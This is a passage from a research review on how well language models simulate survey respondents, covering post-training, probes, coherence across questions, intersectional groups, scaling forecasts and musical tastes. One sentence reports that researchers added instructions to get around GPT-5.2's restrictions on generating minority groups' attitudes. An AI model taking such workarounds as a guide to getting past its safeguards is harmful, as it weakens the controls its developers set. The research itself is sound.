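
Post-trained models were generally better at estimation than base models, and Claude Opus 4.6, the only frontier model tested, had the lowest error. But post-training improved estimates less reliably for particular groups than for the public. It reduced the small Olmo model's total variation error from 0.235 to 0.175 for Americans in general but raised it from 0.268 to 0.370 for very conservative people. Estimates for very conservative people also got worse in the other two pairs of base and post-trained models,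 though only slightly in one.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six simulated groups were. The average difference between two groups was about 70 percent of the real one in the base models' answers and about double the real one in the post-trained models' answers. The base models also came closer to the real order of the pairs of groups from most similar to most different, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

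The 70 percent may overstate the base models' performance. Two sets of about 85 answers drawn from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.1 by chance, and that counts as a difference between groups. The groups are also large, most are political, and the subject divides Americans by party. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a base model's answers for deaf and hearing parents would differ.

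In these results, a large post-trained model that outputs percentages is the best option for someone who only needs the share of people giving each answer. Someone who needs interviews or individual simulated respondents would do better with a base model. Only the leading companies can check whether this holds for the strongest models, because they don't release the base versions.

### Why post-training might have this effect

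Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training turns a model that can continue text by almost anyone into one that writes as a single character, a helpful assistant. They draw on the persona selection model, a theory from researchers at Anthropic. Under this account, a post-trained model asked to answer as a Democrat writes as the assistant playing a Democrat, so its simulated Democrats all resemble one another. Estimation suits this character because a helpful assistant would answer a factual question about public opinion as accurately as it could.

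A simpler explanation is that post-training makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely, with no character involved. That alone could produce the doubled differences. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favor a tax, a difference of 20 points. One way to sharpen a distribution is to square each share and rescale the results to add up to one. For Democrats this gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, and for Republicans 31 percent. The difference is now 38 points, nearly twice the real one.

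To tell the two explanations apart, Grief-Albert and colleagues propose finding the stage of post-training at which the variety disappears and checking whether answers for different groups pass through shared internal representations, as the assistant explanation implies.

Comparing outputs could also show whether post-training only sharpens the base model's distribution. If it does, each group's most common answer should stay the same, and a suitably sharpened copy of the base model's distribution should match the post-trained model's. If post-training instead moves every group toward the answers an assistant would give, sharpening can't be the whole explanation. Raising the temperature doesn't restore variety, but this doesn't rule out sharpening, because temperature acts on individual words and can change an answer's wording without changing the opinion.

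### Consensus and divisive questions

Whether post-training helps also depends on how much people disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, with participants from more than 130 countries, into a standard test of 45 models. For a human distribution P, a prediction Q and an even spread U, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In practice, the researchers divide by the average of TV(P, U) over the dataset, because TV(P, U) is zero when people are evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These models are now well behind the best current ones. Scores rose with model size, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

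Hu and colleagues examined 13 pairs of base and post-trained models to see how the gain from post-training varied with the normalized entropy of the human answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Post-training added up to 40 points on questions with near-unanimous answers. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over bins of similar questions, which vary much less than single questions. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so post-training would tend to help on a question that 90 percent of deaf parents answer the same way and hurt on one that splits them 60 to 40.

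A statistical decomposition suggested that post-training added 6.5 points directly, probably by improving instruction-following, but took away 1.7 points by reducing the spread of the answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the 1.7-point drop to a difference in what pre-training and preference training minimize. Pre-training minimizes Σ p log(p/q), where p is the distribution in human text and q is the model's. If half the people say yes and half say no, a model that always says yes receives an infinite penalty, because q is zero for an answer that people do give. Preference training instead resembles minimizing Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is the distribution that the training rewards. If σ is also half and half, the penalty for always saying yes is only log 2, or about 0.69.

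This explains why leaving out a common answer can increase the second sum only slightly, but not why a model would leave one out, since the second sum is also smallest when q matches σ exactly. The loss of variety must come partly from σ itself, which favors the answers raters prefer, or from training that stops short of the best match.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Hu and colleagues used first-token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the post-trained ones, reasoning that each type does best with that method. The gain from post-training therefore includes the effect of switching methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' letter probabilities tend toward an even spread once order effects are removed, and an even spread is most accurate where people are most divided. Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions could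 come from this tendency rather than from information about who disagrees.

In a second part of the test, Hu and colleagues named a group in the prompt. All five leading models they examined scored lower than they had for the whole population on the same questions. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are and 1.2 points for men and women. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ most, so drops on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

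### Information that the output leaves out

A model may give a poor answer even when it has the relevant information. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Without changing the model, researchers can fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the real survey distribution from one of these lists. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own answer, the list contained information that the model did not use in its answer.

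In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used probes for 22 demographic groups. The probes matched human answers 52 to 66 percent better than the models' next-token outputs did. They were competitive with fine-tuning (further training on survey data) and took nearly 300 times less computation. The information about human answers appeared in the models' middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the final step, which converts the last list of numbers into token probabilities. Changing internal features that respond to particular groups moved the models' answers toward or away from those groups' answers. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also uses models' internal information to improve predictions of people's preferences.

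The improvement in these results may have little to do with groups, even though it seems to offer better simulations of any group. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested Mistral 7B, a small base model from 2023, on 169 groups defined by two features each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. For each group, Robbani fitted the probe to the other groups' answers and used it to predict the answers of the group left out. The predictions from a probe on one small component of the model were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers were.

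Robbani then compared the probes with a method that ignores the group and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the Wasserstein error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for the best probe and only 0.133 for the average of the other groups. The probes had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, and they were almost useless for ranking the groups on a particular question. The correlation between their predicted order and the real one was at most 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers and a possible maximum of more than 0.8.

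Yet the model contains information about how the groups relate to one another. Robbani measured the distance between each pair of groups inside the model and compared it with the average distance between their survey answers on up to 300 questions. The correlation reached about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion. So the model roughly represents which groups tend to think alike, but not which opinion each group holds on a given question.

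Very little of this reaches the output. Replacing the whole description of a group with another moved the answers toward the new group by less than 2 percent of the model's total error. In one example, younger and older people differed by 11 points, but the model's answers shifted by only 1.7 points. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models preserve about 70 percent of the difference between groups, but they counted free-text answers from newer models, while Robbani read letter probabilities from an older one. Their 70 percent also includes movement in any direction, while Robbani measured movement toward the correct answer. These differences may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

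If no survey has covered a group, a researcher would have to fit the probe to other groups' answers, as Robbani did. For deaf parents, this would probably give a better estimate of what parents in general think of implants but capture little of how deaf parents differ.

### Making the answers fit together

All the methods so far handle one question at a time, which is enough if a user wants only the share of deaf parents who favor implants. But suppose the user also asks about schooling in sign language and wants to know how many parents favor both. If, to take an invented example, 30 percent of deaf parents favor implants and 70 percent favor signing schools, those two shares don't determine how many favor both.

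| | Real group | Questions answered separately | Questions answered in sequence | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors both | 10 | 21 | 20 | 10 |
| Implants only | 20 | 9 | 40 | 20 |
| Signing schools only | 60 | 49 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

The simulator in the second column gets both shares exactly right, but it draws each parent's two answers independently, so 21 parents (30 percent of 70 percent) favor both. In the real group, only 10 do. The error matters even more if the user asks about a group defined by an opinion. Among real parents who favor implants, a third want signing schools, compared with 70 percent in the simulation.

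The obvious remedy is to have the model answer the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the context. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, compared this with separate answering, using two models fine-tuned on a European survey of personal values and an international survey of teachers. They measured coherence with Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for how closely people's answers to related questions move together. For r questions with answers Y₁ to Yᵣ,

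α = r / (r − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(Yⱼ) / Var(Σ Yⱼ))

If the answers are independent, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so alpha is 0 no matter how accurate each share is. If they are perfectly positively correlated and have equal variances, alpha is 1.

When the model answered each question separately, the simulated alpha was off by 0.36 to 0.83. Answering in sequence cut the error to between 0.08 and 0.13, but it made the shares on individual questions less accurate in 11 of 12 tests. The third column of the table shows this kind of failure. The links between the answers are right, but 60 of the 130 simulated parents (46 percent) favor implants, when the share should be 30 percent.

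Huang and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict the share for each question and another to generate complete questionnaires, then weighted the questionnaires so that their totals matched the predicted shares. In the example, counting every parent who favors implants as half a parent turns the third column into the fourth. No individual answer changes, so each simulated person stays as coherent as before. The procedure finds the distribution closest to the generated one among all those with the predicted shares. In the researchers' tests, its error in alpha was the lowest in all 12 settings and never exceeded 0.08, and it was usually as accurate on individual questions as answering them separately. But reweighting won't correct the links between answers if the second model gets them wrong.

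The method that best matches a group's answers to single questions can be worse at matching the correlations between questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with fine-tuning on Reddit posts by members of each group, using a small Microsoft model and the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning matched the answers to single questions better for eight of ten groups. Persona prompts came closer to the real correlations between questions, but the match was only 0.158, compared with 0.090 for fine-tuning and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. These correlations are calculated from the average answers of only ten groups, so they show whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, not whether individual simulated people are coherent.

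Simulated people can also be too coherent. The studies of detailed political profiles found that simulated partisans followed their party on nearly everything. Researchers who simulate musical tastes also have to check whether each person's answers are too closely linked.

Estimation avoids the issue only for short questionnaires. A user could ask a model for the share of deaf parents in each of the table's four rows, but 20 questions with four options each have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of answers. For a questionnaire that long, the user has to generate whole respondents, and the method of Huang and colleagues learns the links between answers from complete questionnaires filled in by real people. The method still worked well when they trained it on 1,000 respondents, but few surveys include nearly that many deaf parents.

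## Accuracy for small, mixed and thinly documented groups

A survey with few deaf parents also makes a simulator hard to check, because chance differences between those few and deaf parents in general look like the simulator's errors. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, measured this effect using individual answers from 15 Pew surveys. They randomly split each group's respondents into two halves, and the average total variation distance between the halves was 0.079 for groups with one defining feature, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three.

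This noise can make rare groups look harder to simulate than they are. GPT-4o-mini's error for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was noise, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for more typical combinations of traits. After correcting for noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that rare combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) say in a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, that accuracy deteriorates for rare groups such as Black Republicans. But in their figures, which are for GPT-3.5, the average error was lower for Black Republicans (26.9 percentage points) than for all Republicans (29.5). Data on musical taste don't show lower accuracy for minorities either.

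Three problems can explain a simulator's failure on a small group better than size alone. The training text may contain little by or about the group. Two features of the group may have a combined effect that their separate effects don't predict. Simulated members may also agree with one another more than real members do (homogenization). All three problems could affect a simulation of deaf parents.

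### Groups with little text

The groups in the Pew surveys are American, and most are well documented. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, covered a wider range with World Values Survey data from 17 countries and territories. They defined each group by seven variables: country or region, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and urban or rural residence. The prompt presented these as survey questions the person had already answered, followed by the question to predict. The researchers used only questions that at least 30 members of the group had answered.

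The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same sum Σ p log(p/q) that pre-training minimizes. It is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. If a group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, predicting an 80–20 split gives a divergence of about 0.22, and predicting 89–11 gives about 0.47.

In the first experiment, Ziems and colleagues tested 85 base models that shared an architecture and a source of training text. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and their training took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Error fell steadily as training compute increased, in every region, including those with little English text. Compute explained 85 percent of the variation in error.

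The second experiment used 35 larger or more capable open base models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ziems and colleagues combined each model's scores on general tests, such as knowledge, mathematics and programming, into one measure of ability. This measure explained 60% of the variation in simulation error for Canada (r² = 0.60), but only 8.0% for Myanmar and 6.4% for Pakistan.

Training text probably accounts for part of this difference. Ziems and colleagues counted mentions of ten large cities in each region in a one-billion-token sample of the first experiment's training text. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Burmese cities 761 times, although Pakistan has about six times as many people as Canada. Simulation error followed general ability more closely in regions whose cities appeared more often (rank correlation 0.8).

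That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper lists city counts for only eight regions, and r² measures how well general ability predicts accuracy, not how accurate the simulations are. City-name counts also measure text about a place, which outsiders may have written. Libyan cities appeared slightly more often than South Korean ones, probably because of war reporting rather than because Libyans write more. Text about deaf parents may also have been written by outsiders.

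The errors also differed by region. The lowest average divergence among the 35 models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that simulated Nigerians' answers had only 11 percent of the spread of real Nigerians' answers, compared with 70 to 87 percent in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Fine-tuning on survey data reduced the spread further. Simulated answers also tend to provide as much information as fewer real respondents would when the population is outside rich countries.

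### The forecast for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They start from the lowest error, 0.48, and use the slope from the first experiment, where error falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching zero would take 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

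This calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in compute subtracts 0.25 from the error. But the scaling law stated in the same paper is

log L = β log C + α

where L is the error, C is the compute, and α and β are constants. Under this law, a tenfold increase multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If β is −0.25, the factor is about 0.56. The two assumptions soon lead to different forecasts:

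| Compute | Error if each tenfold increase subtracts 0.25 | Error if each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the subtraction must eventually fail, even if it describes the small models well. Under the stated law, the error never reaches zero, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

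The calculation also takes its slope from the 85 small models but its starting error from the 35 open models, whose developers used different training text and methods. Ziems and colleagues assume that the slope is the same for both sets.

The fitted trend would have to hold far beyond the range of compute used to fit it. Yi 1.5 34B, one of the open models, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7,000 times the top of the fitted range. Multiplying that by 83 gives about 6 × 10²⁵, some 600,000 times the top of the range. To support such extrapolation, the paper cites a scaling law that accurately predicted a model's loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. However, Ziems and colleagues advise treating their forecasts as rough magnitudes.

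Sampling noise also limits measured accuracy. With 30 respondents and four answer options, even a perfect simulator would have an average measured divergence of about 0.05. The experiments are good evidence that more compute reduces the error for Myanmar, but they don't support the figure of 83.

### Features that combine in unexpected ways

More text about deaf people and more text about parents may still not reveal what deaf parents think. In this invented example, half of hearing people and half of deaf people are parents, and the table gives the share who favor implants for deaf infants:

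| | Not parents | Parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Deaf | 50% | 30% | 40% |

About 70 percent of the public favors implants, and deaf people are too few to change that average much. Support averages about 80 percent among parents, 10 points above the public, and 40 percent among deaf people, 30 points below it. Adding both differences to the public's average gives 70 + 10 − 30 = 50 percent for deaf parents, but only 30 percent of them favor implants. People without children are 10 points below the public, so the same method gives 70 − 10 − 30 = 30 percent for deaf people without children, but the real share is 50 percent. The method wrongly ranks deaf parents above other deaf people because the 10-point difference for parents comes almost entirely from hearing parents.

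In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind in real data. They described 978 respondents from a December 2024 national survey to six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each profile gave the person's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party and region, and whether they were religious. Each model then answered 20 questions about climate change as each person.

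White and Hispanic women were more concerned about the climate than men of the same race, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models simulated women as more concerned than men in all three groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, they understated White women's concern relative to White men's by 0.030 and overstated Black women's relative to Black men's by 0.042. A test of gender alone would not show these opposite errors, because across all respondents the models understated women's concern by 0.021.

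The largest errors were for people who were also very conservative. The models understated the concern of very conservative Black men by 0.19 and overstated that of very conservative Black women by 0.05. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents, they overstated men's concern by 0.10 and understated women's by 0.14. These figures are based on very few people. The sample included 105 Black respondents, and if 9 percent of them were very conservative, as in the full sample, only about five were very conservative Black men. The reversal between Black men and women is based on more data, but it also comes from one survey on one subject.

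Such reversals seem to be exceptions in American opinion data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that, on average, a two-feature group's difference from the public nearly equals the sum of the differences for each feature. Predicting two-feature groups by adding the real differences for each feature gave an average total variation error of 0.062, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's own answers. The comparison is somewhat biased toward addition, because the members of each two-feature group also contributed to the single-feature figures. Still, if surveys report how people with each feature differ from the public, adding those differences is likely to work better than asking the model about the combination.

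An average across more than a thousand questions is weak evidence about a question that directly concerns one of the features, such as a question about implants when the feature is deafness. Pollsters also rarely record who is deaf, so a user often wouldn't have both differences to add.

Language models often fail even when adding the effects of a group's features would give the right answer. To find out which features a model uses, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared its errors for mixed groups with its errors for the groups they combine. Suppose a model overstates strong opposition when simulating Republicans and indecision when simulating Black people. When simulating Black Republicans, it should overstate both if it uses both features, but only strong opposition if it ignores race.

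In 75 to 82 percent of cases across eight models, the errors for a group defined by two features were closer to the errors for one of those features alone than to the sum of the errors for both. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78 percent, compared with an expected 40 percent or so if the model fully combined the features and 84 percent if it always ignored one. When groups had three features, the models behaved as if there were at most two in at least 90 percent of cases. Telling the models to combine the features or reason step by step didn't help.

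The models were also poor at choosing which feature to keep. They too often kept gender, which had little relation to most opinions, and dropped race and religion, which had the strongest relation. Post-training doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the base versions of two small open models had the same tendency. The pattern fits the climate results, in which the models gave Black respondents the gender difference found among White and Hispanic ones.

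Better ways of combining features would not yet make the answers more accurate. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o-mini's single-feature predictions, its error rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The predictions for each feature were too inaccurate for addition to help. To predict the answers of deaf parents, for example, a model would first need a good estimate of what deaf people think.

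### Too much agreement within a group

A simulator can identify a group's most common opinion and still assign it to too many members. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) studied this in GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on abortion and unauthorized immigrants. The study divided respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion.

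The variation ratio measures agreement within a group as the share of members who don't give the most common answer. On abortion, this ratio was below 5 percent in 40 percent of the real groups but in 80 percent of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama model. On immigration, it was below 5 percent in 30 percent of the real groups but in nearly all the groups simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

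The real groups were probably less unanimous than these figures suggest. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per group, and a group with only one respondent always counts as unanimous. With more respondents per group, the difference from the models would be larger.

Li and colleagues also tested structural consistency, meaning that the answers for subgroups, weighted by size, average to the answer for the whole group. Real surveys have this property automatically. If half of women are religious, and 20 percent of religious women and 60 percent of other women favor a law, then 40 percent of all women favor it. A language model answers each prompt separately, so its figures may not agree.

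The models' answers about abortion often changed with the traits given in the prompt. When the prompts gave sex, race and education, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompts also gave religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. A user who asks about women directly would therefore get a different result from one who combines the answers for women of every race, education and religion. The immigration answers were more consistent, but largely because they were the same for almost every group.

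Li and colleagues suggest that homogenization comes from training models to be accurate. Suppose 60 percent of a group favors a law and 40 percent opposes it. A model that answers in those proportions matches a randomly chosen member 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A model that always answers "favor" matches 60 percent of the time, so rewarding a model for matching individuals pushes it toward always giving the majority's answer.

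This explains why a reward for correct individual answers can reduce variety, but it doesn't describe pre-training, which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out an answer that people choose. All the models Li and colleagues tested had also gone through post-training, which is a more likely source of the problem.

For the same reason, a test that counts matching answers can rank a simulator that makes a group's answers too uniform above one that reproduces the real distribution exactly. Li and colleagues scored the models by how often their answers would match those of real group members. On abortion, with groups weighted by their share of the population, GPT-4 scored 0.49, while an exact copy of the real distributions scored 0.44.

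How much simulated people agree also depends on how researchers collect their answers. In the climate study, the models' answers had 27.9 percent less variance than the human ones. Kim and colleagues asked for one answer per profile and set most of the models to choose the most likely one, which tends to remove minority opinions. *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns that taking a single answer for each respondent can make a common opinion look almost unanimous. Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead asked models to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people across the options, and the simulated groups disagreed more than the real ones, by roughly the difference between an 80 to 20 split and an even one. Asking for a distribution may therefore prevent false unanimity, but it can make a group with a clear majority look divided.

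Verasight's tests show how a national total can hide such errors. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulation doesn't work. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared answers from 1,500 American adults with those of simulated people who had the same demographic and political features. On approval of President Trump, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by an average of 4 percentage points for the public as a whole and 8 points for racial and age groups. In its simulation, 85 percent of Black respondents disapproved, compared with 70 percent in the survey.

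If about 180 of the 1,500 people were Black, the survey figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 15. The survey figures are less certain for the smallest groups, where errors reached 30 points. The result for Black respondents looks like homogenization, since the model exaggerated a real majority. But exaggerating a majority can't explain why the model put disapproval among people of other races at 40 percent when the survey found 60.

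### Whether newer models do better

Many of these results come from older models, and there is some evidence that newer ones are more accurate for individual groups. On two of the Pew surveys, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's. Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because the surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and results for single-feature groups are public. But error also fell with more compute in the scaling experiments, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

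The newer models were no better at combining features. GPT-5.5's errors resembled those for a single feature in 79 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5's in 78 percent, about the same as the older models. GPT-5.5 was somewhat less likely to drop race and religion, but Claude Sonnet 5 was not.

Shor and colleagues found no clear improvement from older to newer models in a test with 30 policy questions and 17,673 respondents. They calculated each model's median error for Democrats, independents and Republicans, then averaged the three, weighting by group size. The average was 15.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.0 for GPT-5 mini, and 16.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 21.7 for Gemini 3 Flash. These are mostly small, inexpensive models, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the strongest ones.

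Verasight's results were also mixed. In its first test, the newer o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) then told GPT-5 to reason step by step and gave it each person's voting record and opinion on tariffs. This version came within one point of the survey on voting for Congress but was the least accurate of the four they compared on approval of Trump. Even with the added information, the error on immigration was 11.3 points. A different version was most accurate on each question, so a user who checked only one question could easily choose the wrong version for another.

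*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions with 2,000 respondents. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. The questions differed from those in the earlier tests, so the higher error doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse. Morris and Leff also faced a new difficulty, since they had to add instructions to get around the model's restrictions on generating the attitudes of minority groups.

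Larger models can also give more homogeneous answers within a simulated group. In the abortion test, 30 percent of the groups simulated by the smallest Llama model were nearly unanimous, compared with 40 percent for the middle model and 80 percent for the largest. The smallest model was also the least accurate, so its greater variety may partly reflect random error.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and their developers have since released stronger ones. A stronger model may make better use of what people have written and learn more about what deaf people and parents each think. In the invented example, it could still estimate 50 percent for deaf parents, 20 points too high, unless it also has evidence of how deaf parents differ from both groups.

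## Simulating tastes in music and culture

Researchers have mostly tested simulated people on political and social opinions, where the answer to one question is useful by itself. A taste is a pattern of likes across many items, so it matters which likes go together. Someone who likes only country music has a different taste from someone who likes country, opera and hip-hop, though both like country. As with opinions on implants and signing schools, a simulator can get the right share of people who like each item and still give individual people the wrong combinations of likes.

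### Seventeen genres

In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real musical tastes using the 2012 US Survey of Public Participation in the Arts. For each of 9,249 respondents, they wrote a prompt that set the year as 2012 and gave the person's age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, household income, and urban or rural residence. The model then marked, in a single response, which of 17 genres that person liked. They did this 30 times per respondent with GPT-4.1 and 15 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, producing 554,940 simulated sets of answers.

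Real respondents liked 24 percent of the genres on average, or about four of the 17. Simulated respondents liked 40 percent with Claude and 46 percent with the other two models, or about seven or eight genres. The excess was very uneven, as these shares of people who like a genre show:

| Genre | Survey | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
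| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 76% | 89% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Bluegrass | 19% | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Jazz | 28% | 65% | 32% | 57% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 24% | 19% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 11% | 14% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that post-training, which rewards agreeable answers, may make models answer yes too often. That can't be the whole explanation, because a general tendency to agree would raise the estimates for every genre, and all three models underestimated how many people like reggae and Latin music. The largest overestimates were for older American styles such as gospel, bluegrass and classic rock.

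### Which likes go together

The second test measured the link between each pair of genres with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1. Suppose a people like both genres, b like only the first, c like only the second, and d like neither. Then

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If 20 of 100 people like both jazz and blues, 10 like only jazz, 10 like only blues and 60 like neither, V is 1,100 / 2,100, or about 0.52. The 17 genres form 136 pairs. In a faithful simulation, pairs with a strong link in the survey would also have a strong link among the simulated people, but the correlation between the two sets of links was only 0.06. Random resamples of the real respondents reproduced the survey's links almost exactly, so chance in the survey does not explain the mismatch. The models also answered about all the genres together, which rules out the possibility that they lost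 the links by answering each question separately.

| Pair | V in the survey | V in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Blues and bluegrass | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Electronic and gospel | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Some correlations between tastes are too weak partly because the simulated percentages of people who like each thing are wrong. When 96 percent of GPT-4.1's simulated people like classic rock and 74 percent like blues, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.34, even if every blues fan likes classic rock. But GPT-4.1's correlation was only 0.06, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

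Cramér's V also has no sign, so a high value can mean that fans of one genre like the other or that they avoid it. For hip-hop and bluegrass, the share of people who like each genre shows which is true. In GPT-4.1's sample, 18 percent like hip-hop and 71 percent like bluegrass. A positive link between the two could then be at most 0.31, but the measured link was 0.64, so the simulated bluegrass fans must be avoiding hip-hop. Only about 2 percent of them like it, compared with between 13 and 25 percent of real bluegrass fans, depending on whether the weak link in the survey is positive or negative. Anyone using GPT-4.1 to simulate bluegrass fans would therefore get far too many of them, and far too few who like hip-hop.

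Yet the average link looked right: 0.247 in the simulation and 0.264 in the survey. Ma and colleagues classed eight genres as popular because songs in them appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 2005 and 2012. In the 28 pairs of two popular genres, the simulated links were too strong by 0.04 on average. In the 36 pairs of two less popular genres, they were too weak by 0.10. In the 72 mixed pairs, the average error was about zero, although that group includes both the hip-hop and bluegrass link, too strong by 0.54, and the blues and classic rock link, too weak by 0.36. Over all 136 pairs, the average error is

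(28 × 0.04 + 72 × 0 − 36 × 0.10) / 136 ≈ −0.02

This kind of failure doesn't show up in an average. Shuffling the survey's 136 values at random among the pairs would leave the average unchanged, but their correlation with the real links would be about zero. A test of whether tastes fit together therefore has to compare the links pair by pair.

### Age, income, gender and race

Ma and colleagues then tested how taste varies with social position. For each genre, they fitted a formula that predicts the probability of liking it from a person's age, income, gender, race, education and residence. The coefficient for gender, for example, is the difference between women and men who are alike in the other respects. These are some of the differences, in percentage points:

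| Comparison | Genre | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Broadway musicals | +11 | +56 |
| Women minus men | Pop | +8 | +41 |
| Women minus men | Country | +5 | +1 |
| White minus other respondents | Bluegrass | +12 | +50 |
| White minus other respondents | Hip-hop | −11 | −43 |
| White minus other respondents | Pop | +8 | −17 |
| White minus other respondents | Gospel | −13 | −6 |

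Most of the simulated differences were exaggerated stereotypes. Women's greater liking for country, which doesn't fit the stereotype, nearly disappeared. The models also associated alternative rock with youth and classical music with wealth. The age coefficient for alternative rock was about twenty times the real one, and the income coefficient for classical music was 0.102 in the simulation but 0.006 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The simulated age coefficients for country and bluegrass, however, were almost exactly right.

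Ma and colleagues' best explanation is that the internet contains a lot of writing about culture but few records of what particular people listen to. A model's training data may repeat many times that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but it seldom includes one person's full list of likes. This would explain the exaggerated differences. It would also explain the false split between bluegrass and hip-hop, because a model that relies heavily on race to assign both genres will rarely assign them to the same person. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

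Researchers usually expect models to simulate White, wealthy and educated people best, since such people are thought to be well represented in training text. In the music data, the simulation was slightly worse for these groups. Ma and colleagues compared each real person's set of liked genres, A, with the simulated set, B, using the Jaccard distance:

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

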